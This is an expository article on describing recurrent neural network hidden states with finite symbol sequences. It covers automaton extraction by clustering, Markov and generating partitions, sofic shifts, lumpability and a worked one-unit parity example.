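# Describing the hidden states of recurrent networks by finitely many symbols

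## Recurrent networks, automata and symbol sequences

A recurrent neural network is a computer model that reads a sequence, such as the letters of a word, one element at a time. After each element, it carries forward only its hidden state, a list of real numbers that are the activations of its internal units. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each new element changes the hidden state, but ordinary training does not make hidden states easy for a person to read.

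Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to describe recurrent networks as much simpler machines. They collect hidden states from many runs, sort them into a few groups, give each group a symbol, and treat the resulting string of symbols as a record of what the network computes. When this works, a network with a hundred units can behave like a machine with two or three states. But a clustering program returns groups even when the method fails, so a simple state diagram is weak evidence that the description is right.

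### The recurrent map

Write $x_t$ for the input at time $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state just after the network has read it. A single function $F$, fixed once training is over, gives every update:

$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$

Jeffrey Elman described the simple recurrent network in 1988. In this network, $F$ multiplies the old hidden state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the two products and a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each component, so that $F(h, x) = \sigma(Vh + Wx + b)$. A separate readout turns $h_t$ into the output.

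Past inputs affect the network's future behavior only through $h_t$. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that if two different input histories lead to exactly the same vector, the network will treat them alike from then on. This holds only if $h_t$ contains everything the network carries over. Some recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), keep a separate memory cell, which must then be included in the hidden state. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, chose simple networks partly to avoid that complication.

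When the inputs are letters from a finite alphabet, $F$ splits into one map per letter, $F_a(h) = F(h, a)$. Reading the word "abba" means applying $F_a$, then $F_b$ twice, then $F_a$ again. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes an input sequence as inducing a sequence of maps. This makes the network a nonautonomous system, meaning that the map applied to the state changes with the input from step to step. An autonomous system applies the same map at every step, $h_t = G(h_{t-1})$. A recurrent network becomes autonomous if its input never changes, or if a fixed rule computes its next input from its hidden state.

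The same network can behave very differently with and without input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines networks trained to imitate a random process that moves between unseen states and emits symbols. Without input, such a network has a single fixed point, so someone who studied it only in this condition would conclude that it has one state. Under random input, the hidden state circulates on closed orbits and lingers in several slow regions. The orbits are wider when the input is more variable.

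Most classical theory of symbol sequences concerns autonomous maps, so it does not apply directly to a driven network. The standard solution is to include the remaining input in the state. The pair (remaining input, hidden state) then evolves by one fixed rule, which removes the first letter of the input and applies that letter's map to the hidden state. This makes the state space much larger.

### The parity machine

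A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a finite input alphabet, a starting state, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input letter. Some of the states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last letter. The usual small example, which Forcada (2002) also uses in *Neural Networks*, checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It has two states, *even* and *odd*, and *even* is both the starting state and the only accepting state. The automaton switches state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. On the input 1101 it passes through *odd*, *even*, *even*, *odd*, and so rejects the string.

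*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) makes explicit that an automaton described this way is already a driven dynamical system, in which each letter defines a transformation of the set of states. In the parity machine, the letter 0 acts as the identity and the letter 1 swaps the two states. So $\delta$ plays the part of $F$, but the automaton has finitely many states, whereas the network's states form a continuum.

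Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of idealised on-off neurons in 1943, and Stephen Kleene recast them in 1956 in what became the theory of finite automata. In 1967 Marvin Minsky proved that any finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural net. His construction, as Forcada describes it, uses one unit for each pair of state and input letter. Parity has two states and two input letters, so it takes four units, of which one is active at a time.

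The converse also holds if the hidden state can take only finitely many values. The course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) prove this for simple networks with whole-number weights and an activation function that clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Each unit then holds either 0 or 1, so $d$ units give at most $2^d$ different vectors, and the network is a finite automaton without any clustering. Ordinary trained networks have graded activations, so a finite description may not exist, and if one does, somebody has to find it.

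### When two histories count as the same state

A task needs one state for each class of equivalent input histories. Two histories are equivalent if the correct output is the same after both, whatever string comes next. That string can be empty, so the correct output must already be the same for both. As Park and Choi (2026) note in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, once two prefixes share a state, the remaining differences between them are irrelevant to the computation.

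For parity, the histories 1 and 10110 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s, and any continuation adds the same number of 1s to each. The histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent, since their parities differ before anything is added. Every string therefore falls into one of two classes, which are the two states of the machine. Testing whether a binary number is divisible by three gives three classes. Appending a digit $d$ turns the number $n$ into $2n + d$, so only the remainder of $n$ on division by three affects whether later numbers are divisible.

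Given a set of strings, any two strings over the same alphabet belong to the same class if, whatever ending is added to both, the results are either both in the set or both outside it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a finite automaton can recognise the set exactly when the number of these classes is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

Shortening the definition to compare only the next output can miss most of the differences between states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal as long as its column has room. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Almost every pair of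 boards has the same legal next moves, and the differences appear only when a column fills up, which may be hundreds of moves later.

Myhill–Nerode equivalence concerns behaviour, not hidden vectors. Two identical hidden vectors in a recurrent network lead to the same behaviour from then on, but two different vectors can as well. In Minsky's parity net, for example, one unit stands for "the count was even and a 1 arrived" and another for "the count was odd and a 0 arrived". These are different hidden states, but the count is now odd in both, so the net's later behaviour is the same.

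Trained networks do the same on a larger scale. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a 100-unit network on the parity of all strings up to length 10, and it also worked on strings up to length 10,000. The automaton they extracted from its hidden states had far more than two states, but merging the equivalent ones reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Such surplus states make the description larger than necessary but do no harm. It is a more serious mistake to group hidden vectors that would lead to different outputs for the same later inputs.

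### Clusters, regions and itineraries

The practice of interpreting hidden states as automaton states goes back largely to Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar was a finite automaton in which every letter occurs in two places with different successors. After training on 60,000 strings, the network was tested on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others.

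Cleeremans and colleagues then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which arranges vectors in a tree by similarity, on the hidden states from a small set of strings. The large branches matched the nodes of the grammar. But within each large branch, the vectors were sorted further by the path that had led to the node, which no classical automaton would record. The match with the grammar also appeared only when the network had few hidden units. Networks with more hidden units than they needed could pass the same acceptance tests without forming clear clusters for the nodes.

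The traces of the path may look like scatter within a cluster, but they can be necessary for correct predictions a few steps later. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, so that the legal continuations depended on how long the string already was. A network with 15 hidden units used small differences in activation to predict these continuations correctly. After the six letters TSSXXV it predicted two possible successors, and after the seven letters TSSSXXV only one. The same three researchers wrote a longer paper on the subject, *Graded State Machines* (1991).

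Many later studies use k-means clustering, which gives a flat list of groups instead of a tree. The researcher chooses a number $k$ and places $k$ centres among the vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. No round increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, so the process eventually stops, but different starting positions can produce different groups.

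That recipe uses neither $F$ nor the task. K-means groups hidden states by where they are and ignores where they go next. Using it for extraction, the building of an automaton from a trained network's hidden states, assumes that a well-trained network gathers its hidden states into clusters that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task, which is sometimes true. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, find that most of the early work relies on this assumption.

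The $k$ centres also divide the whole space of hidden states, including the parts that no run has visited, because every point has a nearest centre (ties need a convention). A division of the space into finitely many non-overlapping regions is called a partition. If we give each region a symbol, a run of the network becomes a sequence of symbols, called its itinerary, in which the symbol at time $t$ is that of the region containing $h_t$. *Invariants for neural automata* (2023) describes this construction for neural networks and notes that one step of the dynamics corresponds to shifting the symbol sequence by one place.

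A one-unit network shows how much depends on the boundaries. Its hidden state $h$ starts at $h_0 = 0.5$. Reading a 0 changes $h$ to $\tanh(2h)$, and reading a 1 changes it to $-\tanh(2h)$. The sign of $h$ flips with every 1 and stays the same with every 0, so the network computes parity. On the input 110, $h$ takes the values 0.50, −0.76, 0.91, 0.95.

| Boundary | Itinerary on input 110 | Effect of reading a 1 |
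|---|---|---|
| at 0 | plus, minus, plus, plus | always switches the region |
| at 0.8 | low, low, high, high | leads from *low* to *low* the first time, from *low* to *high* the second |

Both rows use the same network. With the boundary at 0, the itinerary is the state sequence of the parity machine. Moving the boundary to 0.8 gives one region two different successors for the same input letter, so no finite automaton can have these two regions as its states.

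### The question, and an older tradition behind it

An itinerary should follow rules of its own, so that the symbols seen so far and the input determine which symbols can follow, and those rules should match what the network does. The first property is of little use without the second. A partition with a single region yields the itinerary AAAA…, which follows a perfect rule but carries no information. Useful partitions lie between this extreme and the opposite one, where a separate region for every observed vector reproduces the recorded runs exactly but predicts nothing about new ones.

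Mathematicians studied this question long before recurrent networks existed. Coven and Nitecki, in *On the Genesis of Symbolic Dynamics as We Know It*, trace its beginnings to the study of geodesics, the straightest possible lines on a curved surface. In 1898 Jacques Hadamard coded closed geodesics on surfaces of negative curvature by finite words and showed that each word belongs to exactly one such curve. In work published in 1921, Marston Morse cut the surface along a family of segments and recorded the order in which a geodesic crosses them. He showed that different geodesics have different codes. He then constructed a suitable non-repeating sequence to prove that some geodesics keep returning close to every part of their path without ever closing up.

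Coven and Nitecki would date the modern subject later, to a 1944 paper by Gustav Hedlund. In their view, Hadamard and Morse still treated the codes as labels for curves, while Hedlund studied the shift on symbol sequences as a dynamical system in its own right. Markov partitions, whose transition graphs give exactly the possible itineraries, came in the 1960s.

This tradition differs from the study of networks in the order of work. Morse first proved that the code assigned different sequences to different geodesics, then drew conclusions from it. Network researchers usually begin by clustering recorded vectors and check afterwards, if at all, whether the symbols are faithful.

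### Transformers have no recurrent state

Most current language models are transformers, which compute their hidden vectors in a fundamentally different way from recurrent networks. A transformer is a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a vector from the layer below's vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The vector at position $t$ is therefore a function of the whole prefix $x_1, \dots, x_t$. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) explains that, unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, this vector does not depend directly on the same layer's vector at position $t-1$.

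A transformer's so-called trajectory is the sequence of activation vectors at successive positions in a chosen layer. One can cluster these vectors and write down an itinerary, but no map $F$ carries each vector to the next, so identical vectors are not guaranteed to have identical futures. Two prefixes may produce the same vector at position $t$ in the chosen layer and different vectors later, because later positions draw directly on all earlier ones.

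The choice of layer raises a further difficulty. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that if a transformer updates a state step by step, each new version has to sit in a higher layer than the last, until the model runs out of layers. A single layer would then contain the state at some positions but not at others. Not every task requires a higher layer for each step. For parity, a model can count the 1s in the prefix all at once, and Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough to recognise any regular language (one with a finite automaton) on strings up to length $n$.

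Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found no clear pattern of merging in the hidden vectors, but they did find one in the attention matrix, the table of weights that sets how much each position draws on each of the others. An itinerary built from the hidden vectors would therefore have missed it. Myhill–Nerode equivalence still applies to transformers unchanged, since it refers only to inputs and outputs, and Vafa and colleagues use it this way.

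## When a symbol sequence preserves the dynamics

How faithful an itinerary has to be depends on its purpose. If we want to read a network as an automaton, the regions must determine its outputs for every input. Mathematicians who study chaotic maps usually want the symbols to identify the trajectory. For some statistical purposes, the symbols only need to follow one another with the right probabilities. A partition can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

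### Each region goes into one region

For a network to act as an automaton, every letter must carry the whole of a region into a single region. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the regions and $F_a$ the map for the letter $a$. For every region $X_j$ and every letter $a$ there must be a region $X_i$ with

$F_a(X_j) \subseteq X_i$

The automaton's transition function is then $\delta(j, a) = i$. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (a DTRNN is a discrete-time recurrent neural network) uses this as the core of its definition of a network that behaves as a finite-state machine. The definition was inspired by Mike Casey's 1996 theorem that a network which computes robustly like an automaton must have such regions. The definition also requires that the initial hidden state lie in the region for the automaton's starting state and that all points of a region produce the same output symbol.

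The regions do not have to cover the whole state space. In the one-unit parity network, with the boundary at 0, an input of 0 maps the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 0.96, and an input of 1 maps it into the interval from −0.96 to 0. The point 0 must be outside both regions because both inputs leave it unchanged. If it belonged to *plus*, an input of 1 would not switch the region.

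The condition is stated for a single step, but it covers inputs of any length. Two hidden states in the same region move to the same region after each letter, so their outputs agree on every input. The drawback is that their itineraries also agree, and so can't be used to tell the two states apart. With $n$ regions, there are at most $n$ itineraries for any fixed input, and the symbols of a network that runs without input must start repeating within $n$ steps.

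Suppose each letter's map is a contraction, so it multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $\lambda < 1$. After each update, we round the hidden state to the nearest grid point, which moves it by at most $\eta$. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $\lambda$ and rounding adds at most $\eta$, so the total error never exceeds $\eta / (1 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the rounded run stays within 0.02 of the true one for inputs of any length. If the space is bounded, the grid is finite, so the rounded system is a finite automaton.

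*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) proves that a symbolic model can match a switched system to any precision chosen in advance, provided that trajectories under the same signal converge. In a switched system, a discrete signal selects the law of motion, much as a letter selects $F_a$. Because the match is only approximate, a hidden state very close to a boundary can round to the wrong side, so the readout has to tolerate small errors.

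### Each region covers whole regions

Maps that stretch need a different condition. A simple, common example is the doubling map, $D(x) = 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Adler's *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* treats 0 and 1 as the same point, which closes the interval into a circle and removes the map's jump.

Cut the circle into two or more intervals and the automaton condition always fails. If every region went into a single region, its images would keep doubling in length while never outgrowing one region, which is impossible. Some region must have several successors. The best we can ask is that its image covers each of those successors completely:

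if $f(X_i)$ meets $X_j$, then $f(X_i) \supseteq X_j$

Here $f$ is any map without input, and we ignore the endpoints of the regions. A partition with this property is a Markov partition. If we draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever the image of $X_i$ covers $X_j$, the possible itineraries are exactly the paths along the arrows.

A trajectory can only move along arrows. Conversely, some trajectory follows every path along the arrows, provided that the image of each region completely covers every region its arrows point to. For the path ABC, the image of B covers C, so some part of B goes to C. The image of A covers all of B, including that part, so some points of A follow the whole path. If the image of A covered only some of B, it could miss the part that goes to C. The same argument, working backwards from the last symbol, gives a starting point for any finite path. For an infinite path,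 the sets of starting points for longer and longer initial pieces are nested. With their endpoints included, these sets share at least one point, which is a starting point for the whole path.

For more general spaces, Adler's version of the condition is that a block of symbols can occur whenever each consecutive pair in it can occur. The set of all sequences that follow the arrows of a finite graph is a shift of finite type. We can also specify it by a finite list of forbidden blocks, here the pairs of symbols with no arrow between them.

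For the doubling map, we now cut the circle at 1/2 and write 0 for the left half and 1 for the right half. Doubling stretches each half over the whole circle, so all four arrows exist and every sequence of 0s and 1s is possible. Starting from 0.3, the trajectory is 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, after which the last four values repeat. The itinerary is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, and these are the binary digits of 0.3. Each new symbol halves the range in which the starting point can lie.

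| Symbols so far | The starting point lies between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 010 | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0100 | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 01001 | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

*From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (2008) describes this as refining the partition backwards. To find the points whose itinerary begins 01, we intersect the left half with the set of points that $D$ sends to the right half.

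### From the itinerary back to the point

The table suggests a map $\pi$ from symbol sequences to points. For a sequence $s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$, keep only the starting points that agree with the first symbol, then the first two, and so on, and take what is left:

$\pi(s) = \bigcap_{n \ge 0} \overline{X_{s_0} \cap f^{-1}(X_{s_1}) \cap \dots \cap f^{-n}(X_{s_n})}$

The bar means the endpoints are included. A partition is generating if these sets always shrink to a single point. Adler's definition requires the largest diameter among them to tend to zero. Dropping the first symbol, written $\sigma$, then matches one step of the map: $\pi(\sigma s) = f(\pi(s))$.

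Even in this good case the correspondence is not quite one to one. The number 1/2 has two binary expansions, 0.1000… and 0.0111…, and so does every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Adler explains why no other coding can avoid this. A continuous one-to-one correspondence would give the circle the same topology as the space of symbol sequences, but the circle is connected and the space of sequences is totally disconnected. A map $\pi$ can still reach every point, give no point more than a fixed number of itineraries, and give most points only one.

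Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems*, point out that a generating partition need not be Markov. A Markov partition also need not be generating, if "Markov" refers only to the covering condition. For example, the map that leaves every point of the interval from 0 to 1 where it is sends each half of the interval exactly onto itself. Cutting the interval in half therefore gives a Markov partition, but all the points in a half share one itinerary, so the partition is not generating. Some writers, such as Jha (2021) in *Markov Modeling of Time-Series Data Using Symbolic Analysis*, exclude such cases by calling a partition Markov only if its itineraries also identify points.

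For a map of an interval that is linear on each region of a Markov partition, *Dimension groups for interval maps* gives a test of whether itineraries separate points. Every loop in the transition graph must have an exit, an arrow that leads off the loop. The example with the motionless points fails the test because each region's only arrow leads back to itself. The doubling map cut at 1/2 passes.

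In more general spaces, Adler's main theorem requires the map to be expansive, meaning that for some distance $c$, two different trajectories cannot stay within $c$ of each other at all times. Any partition into regions smaller than $c$ is then generating. If the partition is also Markov, the theorem provides a map $\pi$ with all the good properties above.

In a contracting network, by contrast, nearby hidden states draw closer together, and cutting the space more finely does not make the later symbols identify the starting state. The automaton condition is still closely related to the Markov condition. Combine the remaining input and the hidden state into one system, as before, and name each cell by the next letter and the current region. A cell $(a, X_j)$ can lead to $(b, X_i)$ for any next letter $b$, but only if $i = \delta(j, a)$. Every path through the graph of these transitions occurs,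 because we can choose the input to match it. The combined partition therefore satisfies Adler's condition on blocks. It is not generating, because the symbols identify the input completely but the hidden state only up to its region, and a description of what the network computes is meant to discard the remaining detail.

### Moving the cut

The doubling map also shows how much a Markov partition depends on its boundaries. If we cut the circle into thirds A, B and C, doubling stretches A over A and B, B over C and A, and C over B and C. The image of each third consists of exactly two of the thirds, so the partition is Markov, and the only forbidden blocks are AC, BB and CA. The trajectory from 0.3 has the itinerary ABABCB…

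With just two regions, L from 0 to 0.4 and R from 0.4 to 1, the image of L runs from 0 to 0.8. It covers L but only part of R, so the partition is not Markov. All four transitions, LL, LR, RL and RR, still occur, so the transition graph allows every sequence. But LRRLR never occurs. A trajectory that begins LRRL is below 0.2 at its fourth point and so below 0.4 at the next, as in 0.38, 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08. The block RRLR does occur, for instance in 0.82, 0.64, 0.28, 0.56. Whether R can follow RRL therefore depends on what came before RRL, which the transition graph does not show.

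We can repair the partition by adding cuts. The image of a region ends where the map sends the region's endpoints. If images are to consist of whole regions, the map must send every cut to another cut. The point 0.4 goes to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, and then back to 0.4. Adding these points gives five regions:

| Region | Image | Regions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 1 and 2 |
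| 2: 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 3 and 4 |
| 3: 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1, then 0 to 0.2 | 5 and 1 |
| 4: 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2 and 3 |
| 5: 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 4 and 5 |

The new partition is both Markov and generating, while the two-region partition was neither. It was not generating because, for example, 0.45 and 0.95 both lie in R and both map to 0.9, so they have the same itinerary.

The size of the repair can change abruptly with the position of the cut. If the cut moves from 0.4 to 0.41, its orbit visits 22 different points before it repeats. Together with the cut at 0, these points make 23 regions instead of five.

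For most positions of the cut, adding finitely many more cuts cannot repair the partition. If the orbit of a cut $c$ repeats a value, then $2^m c$ and $2^n c$ differ by a whole number for some $m \neq n$, so $c$ is rational. The orbit of an irrational cut, such as $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$, therefore never repeats. A repair would need a cut at every point of that orbit, but a finite partition has only finitely many cuts. *Dimension groups for interval maps* proves more generally that a map made of finitely many rising or falling pieces has a Markov partition exactly when the forward orbits of the endpoints of its pieces contain finitely many points.

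Adding regions to a partition that contains the cut $\sqrt{2} - 1$ cannot make it Markov; only moving that cut can. This matters for clustering because k-means places its boundaries without using information about where the map sends them. Cafaro and colleagues found that even for a simple one-dimensional map, the length of memory in the symbol sequence depends sensitively on the position of the cuts.

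### Shifts of finite type and sofic shifts

A partition that fails the covering condition may still have itineraries with a finite description. In the example with the cut at 0.4, L consists of regions 1 and 2 of the repaired partition, and R of regions 3, 4 and 5, so the itineraries in L and R are paths through a finite graph in which several nodes carry the same label. In this graph, a sequence is impossible exactly when it contains LRRLR or LRRRLL. The last five symbols are therefore enough to determine which symbols can come next, although the last one alone is not.

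Sometimes no fixed number of symbols is enough. *Symbolic dynamics* (Béal, Berstel and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the even shift, the set of sequences of a's and b's in which an even number of b's separates any two consecutive a's. A two-state machine generates it. In the state *even*, the machine can emit an a and stay, or emit a b and move to *odd*, where it can only emit a b and return to *even*.

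No finite list of forbidden blocks defines this set. Suppose one did, and let $n$ be the length of its longest block. Consider two sequences, one that endlessly repeats an a followed by $n$ b's, and one that endlessly repeats an a followed by $n+1$ b's. In both sequences, the blocks of length $n$ are exactly those with at most one a, so the shorter blocks also match. The list therefore rules out both sequences or neither. But exactly one of $n$ and $n+1$ is even, so only one of the sequences belongs to the even shift.

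The even shift is a sofic shift. A set of sequences is sofic if it can be defined by a list of forbidden blocks, possibly infinite, that some finite automaton recognises. *Dynamics and computation in functional shifts* equivalently defines a sofic shift as the image of a shift of finite type under a rule that maps each window of fixed length to one symbol. Every shift of finite type is sofic, but the even shift is not of finite type. Béal and colleagues describe sofic systems as essentially the same as finite automata, except that symbolic dynamics deals mostly with infinite sequences and treats every state as both initial and final.

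A recurrent network sometimes has to remember a state rather than just a few recent symbols. In the even shift, an a is legal only if the number of b's since the last a is even, so the network must track that parity however far back the last a was. The same problem arises when a cluster merges two regions of a Markov partition. A finite machine still generates the itinerary, but the visible symbol may no longer determine the machine's state. A table of transitions between clusters then allows sequences that the network never produces, even though a correct finite automaton exists.

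### Lumpability

Shifts of finite type describe which symbols can follow which, and leave open how often they do. Frequencies are the subject of lumpability, a condition on Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state's probability depends only on the current state. Suppose we merge some states of a chain and record only the merged states. According to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), this typically destroys the Markov property. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the theorem of John Kemeny and Laurie Snell on when the property survives. Write $P(x, y)$ for the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$. For every pair of merged groups $X_i$ and $X_j$, the sum

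$\sum_{y \in X_j} P(x, y)$

must have the same value for all states $x$ in $X_i$.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. After a sunny day, the next day brings rain or snow with probability 1/2 each. After rain or snow, the same weather continues with probability 1/2, and the other two kinds have probability 1/4 each. Rain and snow both lead to sun with probability 1/4 and to rain or snow with probability 3/4, so we can merge them into "bad weather" and get a Markov chain with two states.

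Merging sun and rain into "no snow" does not preserve the dynamics, because rain is followed by another day without snow with probability 3/4, and sun with probability only 1/2. The next symbol in the merged record therefore depends on more than the last one. On the first day without snow after a snowy day, sun and rain are equally likely, so the next day is free of snow with probability 0.625. On the second such day in a row, rain is four times as likely as sun, and the probability rises to 0.7.

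*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* also gives a shortcut based on symmetry. Exchanging rain and snow leaves all the transition probabilities in Oz unchanged, which is enough to make the merger valid. Checking every possible merger quickly becomes impractical, since ten states can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) therefore uses the eigenvectors of the transition matrix to look for valid groupings.

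A recurrent network has no randomness of its own, so the probabilities must come from the input. If the letters are independent and the letter $a$ has probability $p(a)$, a hidden state $h$ moves into region $X_j$ with probability

$\sum_{a:\, F_a(h) \in X_j} p(a)$

Lumpability requires this sum to be the same for all $h$ in a region. The automaton condition guarantees it, because each letter sends all the hidden states in a region to the same next region. The converse is false. Suppose that from one hidden state the letter 0 leads to region A and 1 leads to region B, and that from another state in the same region the letters do the reverse. If both letters have probability 1/2, the two states have equal chances of reaching A and B. The symbols then have the right statistics, but the current symbol and the next letter don't determine the next symbol. If 0s make up 90% of the input, the two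 states have different chances of reaching A and B, so lumpability fails too. Passing a test of lumpability on one input distribution is therefore weak evidence that the symbols capture the network's computation.

For a map with neither input nor noise, lumpability reduces to the automaton condition. Each point has a single successor, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1, and they can be equal across a region only if the whole region maps into a single region. The doubling map cut at 1/2 fails this condition, since 0.1 stays in the left half and 0.3 leaves it. Yet if we draw the starting point uniformly from the circle, its binary digits behave like tosses of a fair coin. This behavior depends on how we draw the starting point. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) studies the corresponding notion for Markov chains, called weak lumping, where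 the merged process may be Markov for some starting distributions but not others. Kemeny and Snell's condition makes it Markov for all of them.

The word "Markov" thus has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. *Entropy-based Generating Markov Partitions for Complex Systems* (Rubido, Grebogi and Baptista, 2017) describes the symbols from a generating Markov partition as memoryless, as if independent random sources had produced them. That is true of the doubling map cut at 1/2 but not of the cut into thirds, where A can lead to B but never to C.

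### When a Markov partition exists

The main existence theorems are about hyperbolic systems. In a hyperbolic system, the directions of small displacements at each point split into two groups. Displacements in the first group shrink exponentially as the map runs forwards, those in the second grow exponentially, and no direction is neutral. The same bounds on these rates hold at every point, and the map carries shrinking directions to shrinking directions and growing ones to growing ones.

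Adler's example is a map of the torus, a square whose opposite sides are joined, that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, x)$ and drops the whole-number parts. Each step stretches lengths by a factor of 1.618 in one direction. In another, it shrinks them to 0.618 of their size and reverses the orientation. Adler divides the torus into three rectangles with sides along these directions. The map makes each rectangle longer and thinner, and wherever the image meets one of the three rectangles, it crosses that rectangle from end to end in the stretching direction. This is the two-dimensional form of covering whole regions. The future symbols locate a point along the stretching direction, and the past symbols locate it along the shrinking one. Knowing $n$ symbols on each side of the present locates the point to within a constant times $0.618^n$.

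Kenneth Berg discovered Markov partitions for the torus in 1966. In 1968 Yakov Sinai proved that they exist for invertible smooth maps that are hyperbolic on the whole space. Rufus Bowen extended the result in 1970 to maps that satisfy Stephen Smale's Axiom A. Such maps need to be hyperbolic only on the set of points near which trajectories keep returning, and periodic points must come arbitrarily close to every point of that set.

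Adler outlines Bowen's argument, which starts by covering the set with small overlapping pieces and drawing an arrow from one piece to another whenever the image of the first intersects the second. Paths through this graph give each point far too many codes, sometimes uncountably many. But the points that share a current symbol form generalised rectangles with the covering property. Bowen discards rectangles without an interior and cuts up those that overlap, preserving the property, until a proper partition remains.

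The theorems guarantee that a Markov partition exists, but they don't make it easy to find. For hyperbolic maps of the three-dimensional torus, Bowen proved that the contracting boundary of a region cannot have a tangent plane at any point, so it must be a fractal. K-means separates clusters with flat boundaries, so it cannot produce a Markov partition for these maps with any number of clusters. Rubido and colleagues note that an exact Markov partition requires infinitely precise knowledge of the stretching and shrinking directions, and they approximate one with straight cuts instead.

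Weaker forms of hyperbolicity can also lead to a partition with infinitely many regions. Following work by Omri Sarig in 2013, *Summable Orbits* (2022) adapts the methods of Sinai and Bowen and obtains a countable partition.

A trained network need not be hyperbolic. Training can produce neutral directions because they help with the task. For example, a unit that adds up its inputs, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, keeps the distance between any two hidden states constant if both receive the same inputs. Neutral directions can also appear when they don't serve the task. *Structural Stability and Hyperbolicity Violation in High-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* measures the Lyapunov exponents of several thousand neural networks, used as maps with 4 to 256 dimensions. These exponents are the average exponential rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. In higher-dimensional networks, the exponents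 changed more smoothly as a network parameter varied. An exponent that passes smoothly from positive to negative must be zero in between, and hyperbolicity fails at that parameter value.

The theorems of Sinai and Bowen also assume an invertible map without input, whereas a driven network receives input and may map different hidden states to the same next state. The automaton condition does not require hyperbolicity, invertibility or the absence of input.

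## Clustering hidden states and reading off an automaton

The automaton condition applies to every hidden state in a region, including those that no recorded run reached. Extraction can only infer an automaton from a finite sample of recorded hidden states. Henrik Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined the goal as a model, typically a finite state machine, that mimics the network well enough and is easier to understand.

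*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that most methods follow. We run the network on many strings, store the hidden state after every letter, and divide the stored vectors into regions. For each region and letter, we count how often each region comes next and keep one as the automaton's transition. A standard algorithm then reduces the automaton to its smallest equivalent, and we compare the result with the network on test strings.

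### A parity network with one unit

A steeper version of the earlier one-unit parity network is small enough to work through these steps by hand. It changes $h$ to $\tanh(3h)$ on a 0 and to $\tanh(-3h)$ on a 1. The network starts at $h_0 = 0.5$ and accepts a string if $h$ is positive at the end. As before, the input affects only the sign of $h$, so $|h|$ goes through the same values on every string: 0.5, 0.905, 0.991, and from then on about 0.995.

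Running the network on all 1,024 strings of length 10 gives 10,240 transitions. With a cut at 0, they never conflict:

| Region | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus (start) | plus | minus | accept |
| minus | minus | plus | reject |

This is the parity machine. Adding a cut at 0.8 divides *plus* into two regions, and the same runs give a larger table:

| Region | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Output |
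|---|---|---|---|
| weak plus (start) | strong plus | minus | accept |
| strong plus | strong plus | minus | accept |
| minus | minus | strong plus | reject |

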